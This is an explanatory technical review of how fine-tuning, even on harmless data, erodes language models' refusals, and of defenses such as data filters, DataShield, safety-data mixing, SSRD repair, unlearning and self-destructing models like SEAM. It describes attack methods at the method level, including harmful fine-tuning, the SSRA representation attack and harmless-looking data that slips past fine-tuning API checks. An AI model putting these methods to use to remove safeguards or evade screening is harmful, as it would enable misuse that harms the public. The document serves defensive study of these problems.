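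OpenAI tested whether an attacker could raise gpt-oss-120b, the larger model, to the "High" level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for dangerous capabilities. It concluded that the model stayed below that level in both areas, even after training with OpenAI's own advanced methods. In most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model performed nearly as well as the maliciously trained version without any such training.

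METR (2025), an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method. Its review covered two of the three categories the framework tracks, biology/chemistry and cybersecurity. METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release the weights. The review therefore supports the way OpenAI tested these risks more than the decision to release.

Thinking Machines ran a narrower test on Inkling and a smaller version before their release in July 2026. It fine-tuned variants to comply with harmful requests, then tested their capabilities in cybersecurity and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The variants provided no new help compared with existing open-weight models.

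The Inkling test estimates what someone could get by removing the model's refusals, so it matches SSRA or benign fine-tuning more closely than the gpt-oss test does. The gpt-oss test also covers an attacker with the money and skill to teach the model something new. A model that lacks a dangerous skill but could learn it quickly might pass the Inkling test and fail the gpt-oss test.

Both developers also compared their models with existing open-weight models. This is a reasonable way to judge whether one more release adds to the danger, because an attacker could use an existing model instead. But each release can raise the baseline for the next comparison, so a series of releases could make dangerous help much easier to get even if each added only a little. Thinking Machines acknowledges that its conclusion may not hold as its models become more capable.

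### Who answers for a modified model?

Both companies consider how a model could be changed after release when deciding whether to release it. OpenAI tested whether an attacker could push gpt-oss over a threshold in OpenAI's framework, instead of testing only the version it planned to publish. Thinking Machines says refusals can't count as a lasting safeguard in an open-weight model because users can train them away. On this view, a developer should release a model only if it would be acceptable without its refusals, and it makes little difference whether an attacker uses harmful answers to remove them.

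The European Union's AI Act sets rules for providers of general-purpose models, and a company that fine-tunes someone else's model can become a provider too. In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission said this happens only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rough test is whether the change used more than a third of the computing that went into training the original model.

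Fine-tuning to weaken refusals falls far below that threshold. For a model of a given size, the computing needed is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so fine-tuning on a million tokens takes about a ten-millionth of the computing needed to train the same model on 10 trillion. Under this test, a company or person who weakens a model's refusals, whether accidentally or on purpose, would not normally become its provider. They could still have duties under other parts of the Act or other laws, for instance because of how they use the model.

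Developers also set conditions by contract. Thinking Machines' *Model Acceptable Use Policy*, from July 2026, covers Inkling's weights and any modified version, and applies to anyone who downloads them. The policy gives the company grounds to object to misuse, but the company can't take back a downloaded copy. For models that stay on its servers, it can suspend customers who break the rules. The service terms also make customers responsible for their training data and disclaim Thinking Machines' liability for the models customers create, so a customer who accidentally damages a model may have to deal with the consequences alone.

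## What protects a model when the training data look harmless?

A provider of hosted fine-tuning can screen the data, change how the training runs, or repair and test the model afterward. A developer that publishes its model's weights can act only before release. Researchers built most of these defenses to stop harmful examples, so they may not help when the data contain none.

### Filters that look for harmful content

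The simplest defense is to check the training data and reject anything harmful. Gong and colleagues tested four automatic filters: OpenAI's moderation service, two versions of Meta's Llama Guard, and a small classifier called GPTFuzz. They ran the filters on safe and unsafe examples of web text, requests and answers.

The filters usually recognized more than 90% of the safe text, but their results on unsafe text varied much more. OpenAI's service detected harmful web text well but was much worse at detecting harmful requests and answers. GPTFuzz did well only on harmful answers, and both versions of Llama Guard did poorly on all three types of harmful text.

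Making a filter stricter means rejecting more harmless text. Even a filter that correctly accepts 90% of safe text rejects 100 of every 1,000 harmless examples. Speed is less of a problem, since the fastest filter checked 100 texts in about a second and the slowest in about a minute.

Harmful examples that filters miss can make a model much less safe. Gong and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on ten harmful examples that both OpenAI's service and Llama Guard had rated as safe. The attack success rate (ASR) rose by 21 percentage points with examples from one collection and by 63 with those from another.

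A better filter would have caught those examples, but no filter can catch harmful examples in data that contain none. Wang, Hu and colleagues ran Llama Guard over the datasets in their 2026 study. It flagged every example in the harmful dataset, 0.6% of ordinary Alpaca data, and none of the harmless requests that the team had rewritten to make refusal more likely. It flagged none of these partly because the team had already removed examples that another safety classifier labeled harmful. Training on the rewritten requests still weakened refusals far more than training on ordinary data did. Llama Guard flagged 5% of the identity-shifting examples, but training on those did almost no damage to the same models.

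People can also exploit this weakness on purpose. *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, showed that harmless-looking data can get past the checks on OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

### Screening by predicted effect

A provider can estimate what training on an example would do to the model, instead of asking whether the example is harmful. The gradient and outlier scores that attackers could use to find damaging examples can also help a defender remove them. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues designed their DataShield score for this purpose. They argue that gradients are noisy, and that other methods take a lot of compute because they train a separate ranking model or run many tests to find which layers matter.

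DataShield starts with *N* harmful requests, each paired with an answer that complies and one that refuses. At a given layer, write *a*<sub>*i*</sub> for the average of the model's vectors over the tokens of the compliant answer to request *i*, and *r*<sub>*i*</sub> for the same average over the refusal. The compliance direction at that layer is the average difference between the two:

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (a_i - r_i)$$

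The method then picks the layer where this direction separates the two kinds of answer most clearly. For each layer, it calculates the share of variation along the direction that lies between the two groups. Suppose two compliant answers fall at 4 and 6 and two refusals at −6 and −4. The variation is 100 between the groups and 4 within them, so the layer scores 100/104, or about 0.96. A layer where the groups overlapped would score much lower. DataShield then rates each training example by how far it shifts along the chosen direction, and the provider leaves out those with the largest shifts.

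Zhang, Zhou and colleagues report that this method separates high-risk from low-risk data in Alpaca and Dolly for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One drawback is that the defender needs harmful answers to find the direction, even though the attacker needs none.

Screening of this kind also has a more basic limit, which is that removing the most influential examples can leave most of the effect in place. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues attribute the rise in compliance to the combined effect of all the training examples, with some contributing more than others. If 100 examples in a set of 1,000 each had three times the effect of each of the others, removing them would eliminate only a quarter of the total effect. This fits Guo and colleagues' earlier finding that even the lowest-ranked examples can do serious damage.

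The provider may also remove data that the customer needs. DataShield tends to give its highest scores to open-ended questions with long answers, which a company would want for training a writing assistant. Different scoring methods also select different examples, so a provider can't assume that data with a low score from one method are safe.

### Adding safety examples during training

If a provider can't identify the damaging examples, it can add others that teach the model to refuse harmful requests. In an early test of this idea, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, 2023) added between 100 and 2,000 harmful requests with safe answers to 20,000 Alpaca examples and trained three models on the mixtures. A few hundred safety examples, or about 3% of the data, made the models substantially safer without lowering their scores on standard tests. With too many, the models began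 to refuse harmless questions that sounded dangerous, such as how to kill weeds.

Those models had no earlier safety training, so the study shows that a few safety examples can teach a model to refuse, which isn't quite the same as protecting refusals it has already learned.

Ham, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough*, compared several defenses on Llama-3-8B, including one that mixes safety examples into the customer's data. They did the safety training themselves, then fine-tuned the model on 1,000 examples. When all 1,000 were school mathematics problems, the undefended model gave harmful answers to 2.2% of harmful requests, and mixing in safety examples lowered this to 1.0%. It also raised accuracy on the mathematics from 41.1% to 44.4%. When half the data were harmful, the same defense lowered the rate of harmful answers only from 71.3% to 53.7%.

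Some defenses reduced accuracy more. A method called LDIFS, which keeps the model's internal features close to their original values, also lowered harmful answers to 1.0% on the harmless data, but mathematics accuracy fell to 18.0%. Vaccine, which uses safety training to prepare the model for disturbances, lowered harmful answers to 1.3% and accuracy to 22.9%. A customer with harmless data would lose about half the benefit of fine-tuning for a safety gain of around one percentage point.

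Ham and colleagues propose a larger change, which is to start from the base model and teach it the customer's task and refusals together. In a first test, training on 1,000 mathematics problems and 1,000 safety examples at once gave 0.9% harmful answers and 47.6% accuracy. Doing the safety training first and the mathematics second gave 4.9% and 42.8%. But training on both together often pulled the weights in opposite directions, so they added a safety-trained teacher model. The new loss is

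$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\ell(x_i,y_i) + \frac{\alpha}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} D\big(p_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\mid s_j),\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid s_j)\big)$$

The first part is the ordinary loss on the customer's *N* examples. The weight *w*<sub>*i*</sub> is 0 if the teacher's representations suggest that a request is harmful, and 1 otherwise. The second part uses *M* safety examples *s*<sub>*j*</sub> to pull the model's probabilities toward the teacher's, and α sets the strength of this pull.

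If the customer's data are harmless, every *w*<sub>*i*</sub> should be 1, and the filter has no effect. The second part still teaches the model to refuse, so this defense doesn't depend on finding anything harmful. But the provider has to redo the safety training for every customer, which may be impractical for a developer whose safety training involves far more than a few thousand examples.

Adding ordinary data is no substitute for safety examples. Wang, Hu and colleagues mixed their 1,000 rewritten requests with up to 2,000 dialogue summaries or mathematics problems. The average harm score fell from 2.47 to between 1.53 and 2.43, depending on the mixture, and in all but one mixture at least 79% of answers contained no refusal phrase.

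### Limiting how far training moves the model

A provider can also leave the data alone and restrict the training. Careful settings and averaging the weights can prevent much of the damage from harmless data, as Kim and colleagues showed. Guo and colleagues tested two other restrictions, LoRA and a method that looks for "flatter" solutions. In its basic form, the flatter method minimizes

$$\max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert\le\rho} L(\theta+\epsilon)$$

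instead of the ordinary loss *L*(θ). It looks for weights at which the loss stays low even after the worst small change, ε, of size up to ρ. Guo and colleagues used a version that adapts to the scale of the weights.

The table shows the ASR after training on 100 and then 5,000 Alpaca examples, averaged over two runs. "Extra safety" means the model had first trained on about 10,000 more safety examples.

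| Model | Standard training | Flatter method | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.4%, 71.2% | 63.3%, 68.5% | 2.4%, 44.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, extra safety | 59.6%, 67.6% | 42.1%, 49.4% | 11.0%, 31.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.6%, 57.9% | 32.7%, 60.3% | 4.5%, 9.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, extra safety | 67.5%, 57.6% | 24.5%, 34.2% | 2.5%, 16.7% |

LoRA protected all four models well at 100 examples. At 5,000 examples its protection had weakened, though much less on Qwen2.5-7B than on Llama-3.1-8B. The flatter method helped less, possibly because it looks for a flat region of the customer's loss and its formula doesn't account for refusals.

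The ASR after standard training on 5,000 examples is a poor baseline, because a provider would never release the resulting model. Llama-3.1-8B scored 28.0% on a broad knowledge test after this training, where guessing would give 25%. With LoRA, it scored 65.3%.

More recent methods try to protect refusals directly. *RefusalGuard* (2026) aims to preserve the arrangement of internal representations that refusals depend on. In its experiments, ordinary LoRA training on school mathematics substantially weakened safety in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, while training with RefusalGuard preserved much more of it and the models still did well at mathematics. The large loss of safety in Llama-3.1-8B is surprising, because the model kept refusing after the same kind of training in experiments by Cao and colleagues. Cao and colleagues also describe a 2025 method that limits how far training can shift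 a model along its refusal direction, because that direction had drifted during harmless instruction training.

These methods are better suited to harmless data than a filter, because they protect refusals whatever the examples contain. But they only protect the part of the model that the researchers chose. When Lee, Lee and colleagues froze more than half of Llama's layers, harmful fine-tuning still removed the model's refusals by changing the remaining layers.

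### Moving harmful requests back with SSRD

If a model's refusals have already weakened, a provider can try to restore them with Gong and colleagues' Self-Supervised Representation Defense (SSRD). Their attack, SSRA, moves the model's internal representations of harmful requests toward those of harmless ones, and SSRD moves them back to where the original model had them.

Let *x*<sub>*i*</sub> be the fine-tuned model's representation of a harmful request, and *u*<sub>*i*</sub> the original model's representation of the same request. With *d* again measuring distance, the loss for *n* requests is

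$$L_{\text{SSRD}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d(x_i, u_i)$$

In the earlier two-coordinate example, the original model placed a harmful request at (2, 4), and training moved it to (2, 1). SSRD pulls it back to (2, 4), where the loss is zero. SSRD gives each harmful request its own target, so requests about fraud and weapons return to different places, whereas SSRA draws all harmful requests toward one central point.

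SSRD needs only a copy of the original model and a set of harmful requests (50 in the experiments), without written answers. Unlike SSRA's loss, SSRD's loss has no term to preserve how the model handles harmless requests, so the repair could in principle disturb its answers to them.

The team compared SSRD with conventional re-alignment on 1,000 requests with safe answers. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) at each stage for models fine-tuned with LoRA.

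| Model (original ASR) | Fine-tuning data | After fine-tuning | After conventional re-alignment | After SSRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B (2%) | 10 harmful examples | 90.0% | 64.0% | 0.0% |
| | 100 harmful examples | 86.0% | 66.0% | 26.0% |
| | 1,000 mathematics problems | 10.0% | 62.7% | 4.0% |
| Beaver-7B (40%) | 10 harmful examples | 80.0% | 55.3% | 20.7% |
| | 100 harmful examples | 90.0% | 40.0% | 38.7% |
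| | 1,000 mathematics problems | 38.0% | 57.3% | 37.3% |
| Mistral-7B (64%) | 10 harmful examples | 80.0% | 76.7% | 80.7% |
| | 100 harmful examples | 92.0% | 78.0% | 83.3% |
| | 1,000 mathematics problems | 80.0% | 74.7% | 86.0% |

SSRD's best result was the first, where it cut Llama's ASR from 90% to 0%, below the original model's. Llama's average accuracy on ordinary tasks ended 2.9 points below the original model's. After the attack with 100 harmful examples, SSRD left the ASR at 26%. It also worked on three models that the team added later, Llama-2-13B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2-7B. Harmful fine-tuning had raised their ASRs to between 82% and 90%, and SSRD brought each to within 3 points of its original value.

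SSRD did little for Mistral, which complied with 64% of harmful requests before any attack. This is partly because SSRD aims to restore the original model rather than make it safer. But it didn't bring Mistral back to 64% either, and in two of the three cases the attack success rate was slightly higher after the repair than before it.

### How strong is the evidence for SSRD?

The mathematics rows are the most relevant here because those training data were harmless. Conventional re-alignment made Llama much less safe, raising its ASR from 10.0% to 62.7%. Fine-tuning had raised Llama's score on school mathematics, the skill the customer wanted, from 23.1% to 25.0%. Conventional re-alignment then lowered it to 6.1%, whereas with SSRD it was 24.7%.

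But training on mathematics had barely weakened Llama's refusals. SSRD lowered the ASR from 10% to 4% on a test of 50 questions, a difference of only three harmful answers. A test after training on Alpaca or Dolly, which can do far more damage, would be more useful, but Gong and colleagues didn't report one.

Conventional re-alignment also looks unusually bad in this comparison, so SSRD's advantage over well-chosen safety examples may be smaller than it appears in the table. Gong and colleagues suggest that re-alignment damaged the safety Llama had learned from human preferences. Guo and colleagues, by contrast, restored refusals with at most 50 safety examples, though their models had earlier trained on explicit refusals, which may have made refusing easier to restore. Some "safe" answers are careful replies rather than refusals, and training on many of these could teach a model to respond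 where it used to refuse.

SSRD apparently hasn't been tested against SSRA, even though the two methods have opposite goals. Every SSRD result in the paper follows supervised fine-tuning. This gap has little practical importance, because SSRA requires the model's weights, and an attacker who holds them has no reason to run a repair. The test would still be scientifically useful, because if moving harmful requests back restored refusals after SSRA, that would be further evidence that the requests' position controls whether the model refuses.

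Gong and colleagues also chose different training settings for SSRD depending on the model and the fine-tuning data. A real provider wouldn't know how a customer's data had changed the model, so it might get worse results. The tests don't show how often a repaired model refuses harmless requests. Llama's mathematics score makes it unlikely that the model refused everything, but it could have become too cautious about sensitive subjects.

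The repair can be repeated. The team attacked and repaired the three main models three times in a row, using ten harmful examples in each attack. The attacks became less effective with each round, and SSRD kept working on every model except Mistral. A provider could therefore run SSRD after every fine-tuning job, including harmless ones.

### Removing harmful knowledge before release

To protect an open-weight model, a developer can try to remove harmful knowledge or behavior before release. Unlearning does this by training the model to do badly on selected material. Gong and colleagues tested two unlearning methods, WMDP and SOUL, and one model-editing method, DINM.

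Each cell in the table gives the ASR after the defense, after fine-tuning the defended model on ten harmful examples, and after attacking it with SSRA instead.

| Defense | Llama-2-7B | Beaver-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINM | 0%, 91%, 27% | 24%, 79%, 37% | 8%, 82%, 12% |
| WMDP | 4%, 95%, 73% | 40%, 78%, 53% | 68%, 79%, 77% |
| SOUL | 4%, 85%, 13% | 32%, 83%, 52% | 34%, 64%, 25% |

The methods gave little protection against harmful fine-tuning, except that SOUL kept Mistral at its original 64%. DINM and SOUL resisted SSRA better, and Gong and colleagues count them as resistant. The same version of SSRA raised the undefended Llama to 83%.

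SOUL's 13% ASR on Llama may be low partly because the model was broken. After that attack, its average accuracy on ordinary tasks was almost 20 points below the original model's. SOUL also left Beaver at 52% after SSRA, almost the same as WMDP, which Gong and colleagues don't count as resistant. The evidence for DINM is stronger, since it kept the ASR down on all three models and accuracy stayed within 3 points of the original.

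DINM probably made the model's harmful knowledge harder for SSRA to reach without removing it. Ten harmful examples brought the ASR on Llama back to 91%, and ten examples can't teach a model about dozens of unrelated crimes.

None of these tests used harmless training data. DINM worked against SSRA, so a defense can work when harmful answers are missing, but this doesn't show that DINM would also preserve refusals when a model is trained on Alpaca.

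### Models that destroy themselves

Another approach is to change a model's weights before release so that training it to be harmful makes it useless. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025) do this with a method called SEAM in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026.

Write *g*<sub>*h*</sub> for the gradient of the loss on harmful examples, *L*<sub>*h*</sub>, and *g*<sub>*b*</sub> for the gradient of the loss on harmless ones, *L*<sub>*b*</sub>. SEAM trains the model so that the two gradients point in opposite directions. If an attacker then takes a small training step on harmful data, with learning rate α, the loss on harmless data changes by about

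$$L_b(\theta-\alpha g_h)-L_b(\theta)\approx-\alpha\,g_h\cdot g_b$$

When the gradients for harmful and ordinary tasks point in opposite directions, their dot product is negative, so each step that teaches the model harmful tasks raises its loss on ordinary ones. A second part of SEAM's loss makes harmful answers harder to learn, which forces an attacker to train for longer and do more damage to the model's ordinary abilities. A third part trains the model to refuse harmful requests. Without it, the model scored close to chance on ordinary tasks even before an attack.

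The trap worked on Llama-2-7B. Under the strongest attacks, the model's average accuracy on four general tests fell from about 51% to below 30%, which is close to guessing on some of them. Under weaker attacks, the model stayed useful but gave few harmful answers. Wang, Zhu and Wang found no attack that made it both harmful and capable. However, an attacker with the original download can start again with a different attack, and the team acknowledges that attacks designed around the trap need more study.

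*SDD* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler method with the same aim. It trains a model to respond to harmful requests with good answers to unrelated questions, such as instructions for making coffee. Learning to give harmful answers then means unlearning good ones, which degrades the model's general abilities. After harmful fine-tuning, a protected Llama-2-7b-Chat's score on a broad knowledge test fell from 47.0% to 29.3%. A drawback is that even before any attack, the model changes the subject instead of refusing, though a variant states a refusal first.

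### Does the trap work without harmful data?

Both methods deliberately keep the trap from going off when the data are harmless, so that honest customers can train the model without ruining it. But the trap also won't go off if harmless data weaken refusals. The model could then lose its refusals and keep all its abilities, which is what the trap is meant to prevent.

The experiments don't show how often this would happen. When Wang, Zhu and Wang trained on Alpaca alone, the average score from a harmfulness classifier was 4.0% with SEAM and 5.0% without it. But the unprotected model had also started at 5.0%, so there was no damage for SEAM to prevent. Ham and colleagues' comparison has the same problem, since only 2.2% of the undefended model's answers were harmful after training on mathematics. Chen and colleagues trained their protected model on ordinary conversations and found that its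 knowledge score rose slightly, to 49.1%, but their main results don't include a safety test after that training.

In a more informative SEAM experiment, Wang, Zhu and Wang trained on 2,000 harmless requests that sounded sensitive, each with a helpful answer. The unprotected model's refusal rate on a separate set of unsafe requests fell from 100% to 90%, while the model with SEAM still refused 98%. The training data resemble the harmless requests that a model wrongly refuses at first. Training on such requests badly damaged safety in the experiments by Wang, Hu and colleagues.

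The trap can't have caused this, because the model's accuracy didn't fall. The formula above may explain it instead. A small training step on harmless data changes the loss on harmful answers by the same amount, −α *g*<sub>*h*</sub> · *g*<sub>*b*</sub>. If the gradients point in opposite directions, learning from harmless examples also makes harmful answers less likely. SEAM might then protect against harmless data without destroying anything. This is only an inference, and it would hold only for data whose gradients resemble those of the harmless examples used to set the trap. An attacker, or a customer by bad luck, might have data whose gradients differ.

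### Testing after every fine-tune

No screening or training method reliably predicts whether a given harmless dataset will weaken a model's refusals. A provider can find out by testing the fine-tuned model, and the same test works whether the cause was an attack, an accident or an unlucky training run.

The test should compare the fine-tuned model with the original on the same harmful requests, using the same judge, because some models comply with many of them even before fine-tuning. It also needs enough requests. If a model refuses all *n* requests in a random sample, its true ASR could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. That upper limit is nearly 6% for 50 requests and about 1% for 300.

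The choice of test requests matters as much as their number. Harmless training can affect some topics much more than others, so a test that covers only violence might miss a model that now helps with fraud. The test should also include jailbreaks, since a model can keep refusing plain requests yet become easier to trick. Harmless requests that sound dangerous should be included too, especially after a repair, to catch a model that now refuses too much. Rating how harmful the answers are helps distinguish a serious failure from a model that has merely stopped using the usual refusal phrases.

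Because results can vary so much between training runs, the provider has to repeat the test whenever the customer trains again, even on the same data.

If a model fails, the provider can block it, try SSRD or a few safety examples, and repeat the whole test. It can also check requests separately while the model is in use. The internal signal that Cao and colleagues measured remains after harmless fine-tuning, so a monitor that uses it could catch some requests that the model no longer refuses.

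OpenAI and Microsoft automatically run a safety test for their customers, but a company that trains an open-weight model on its own machines has to run the tests itself every time it retrains.
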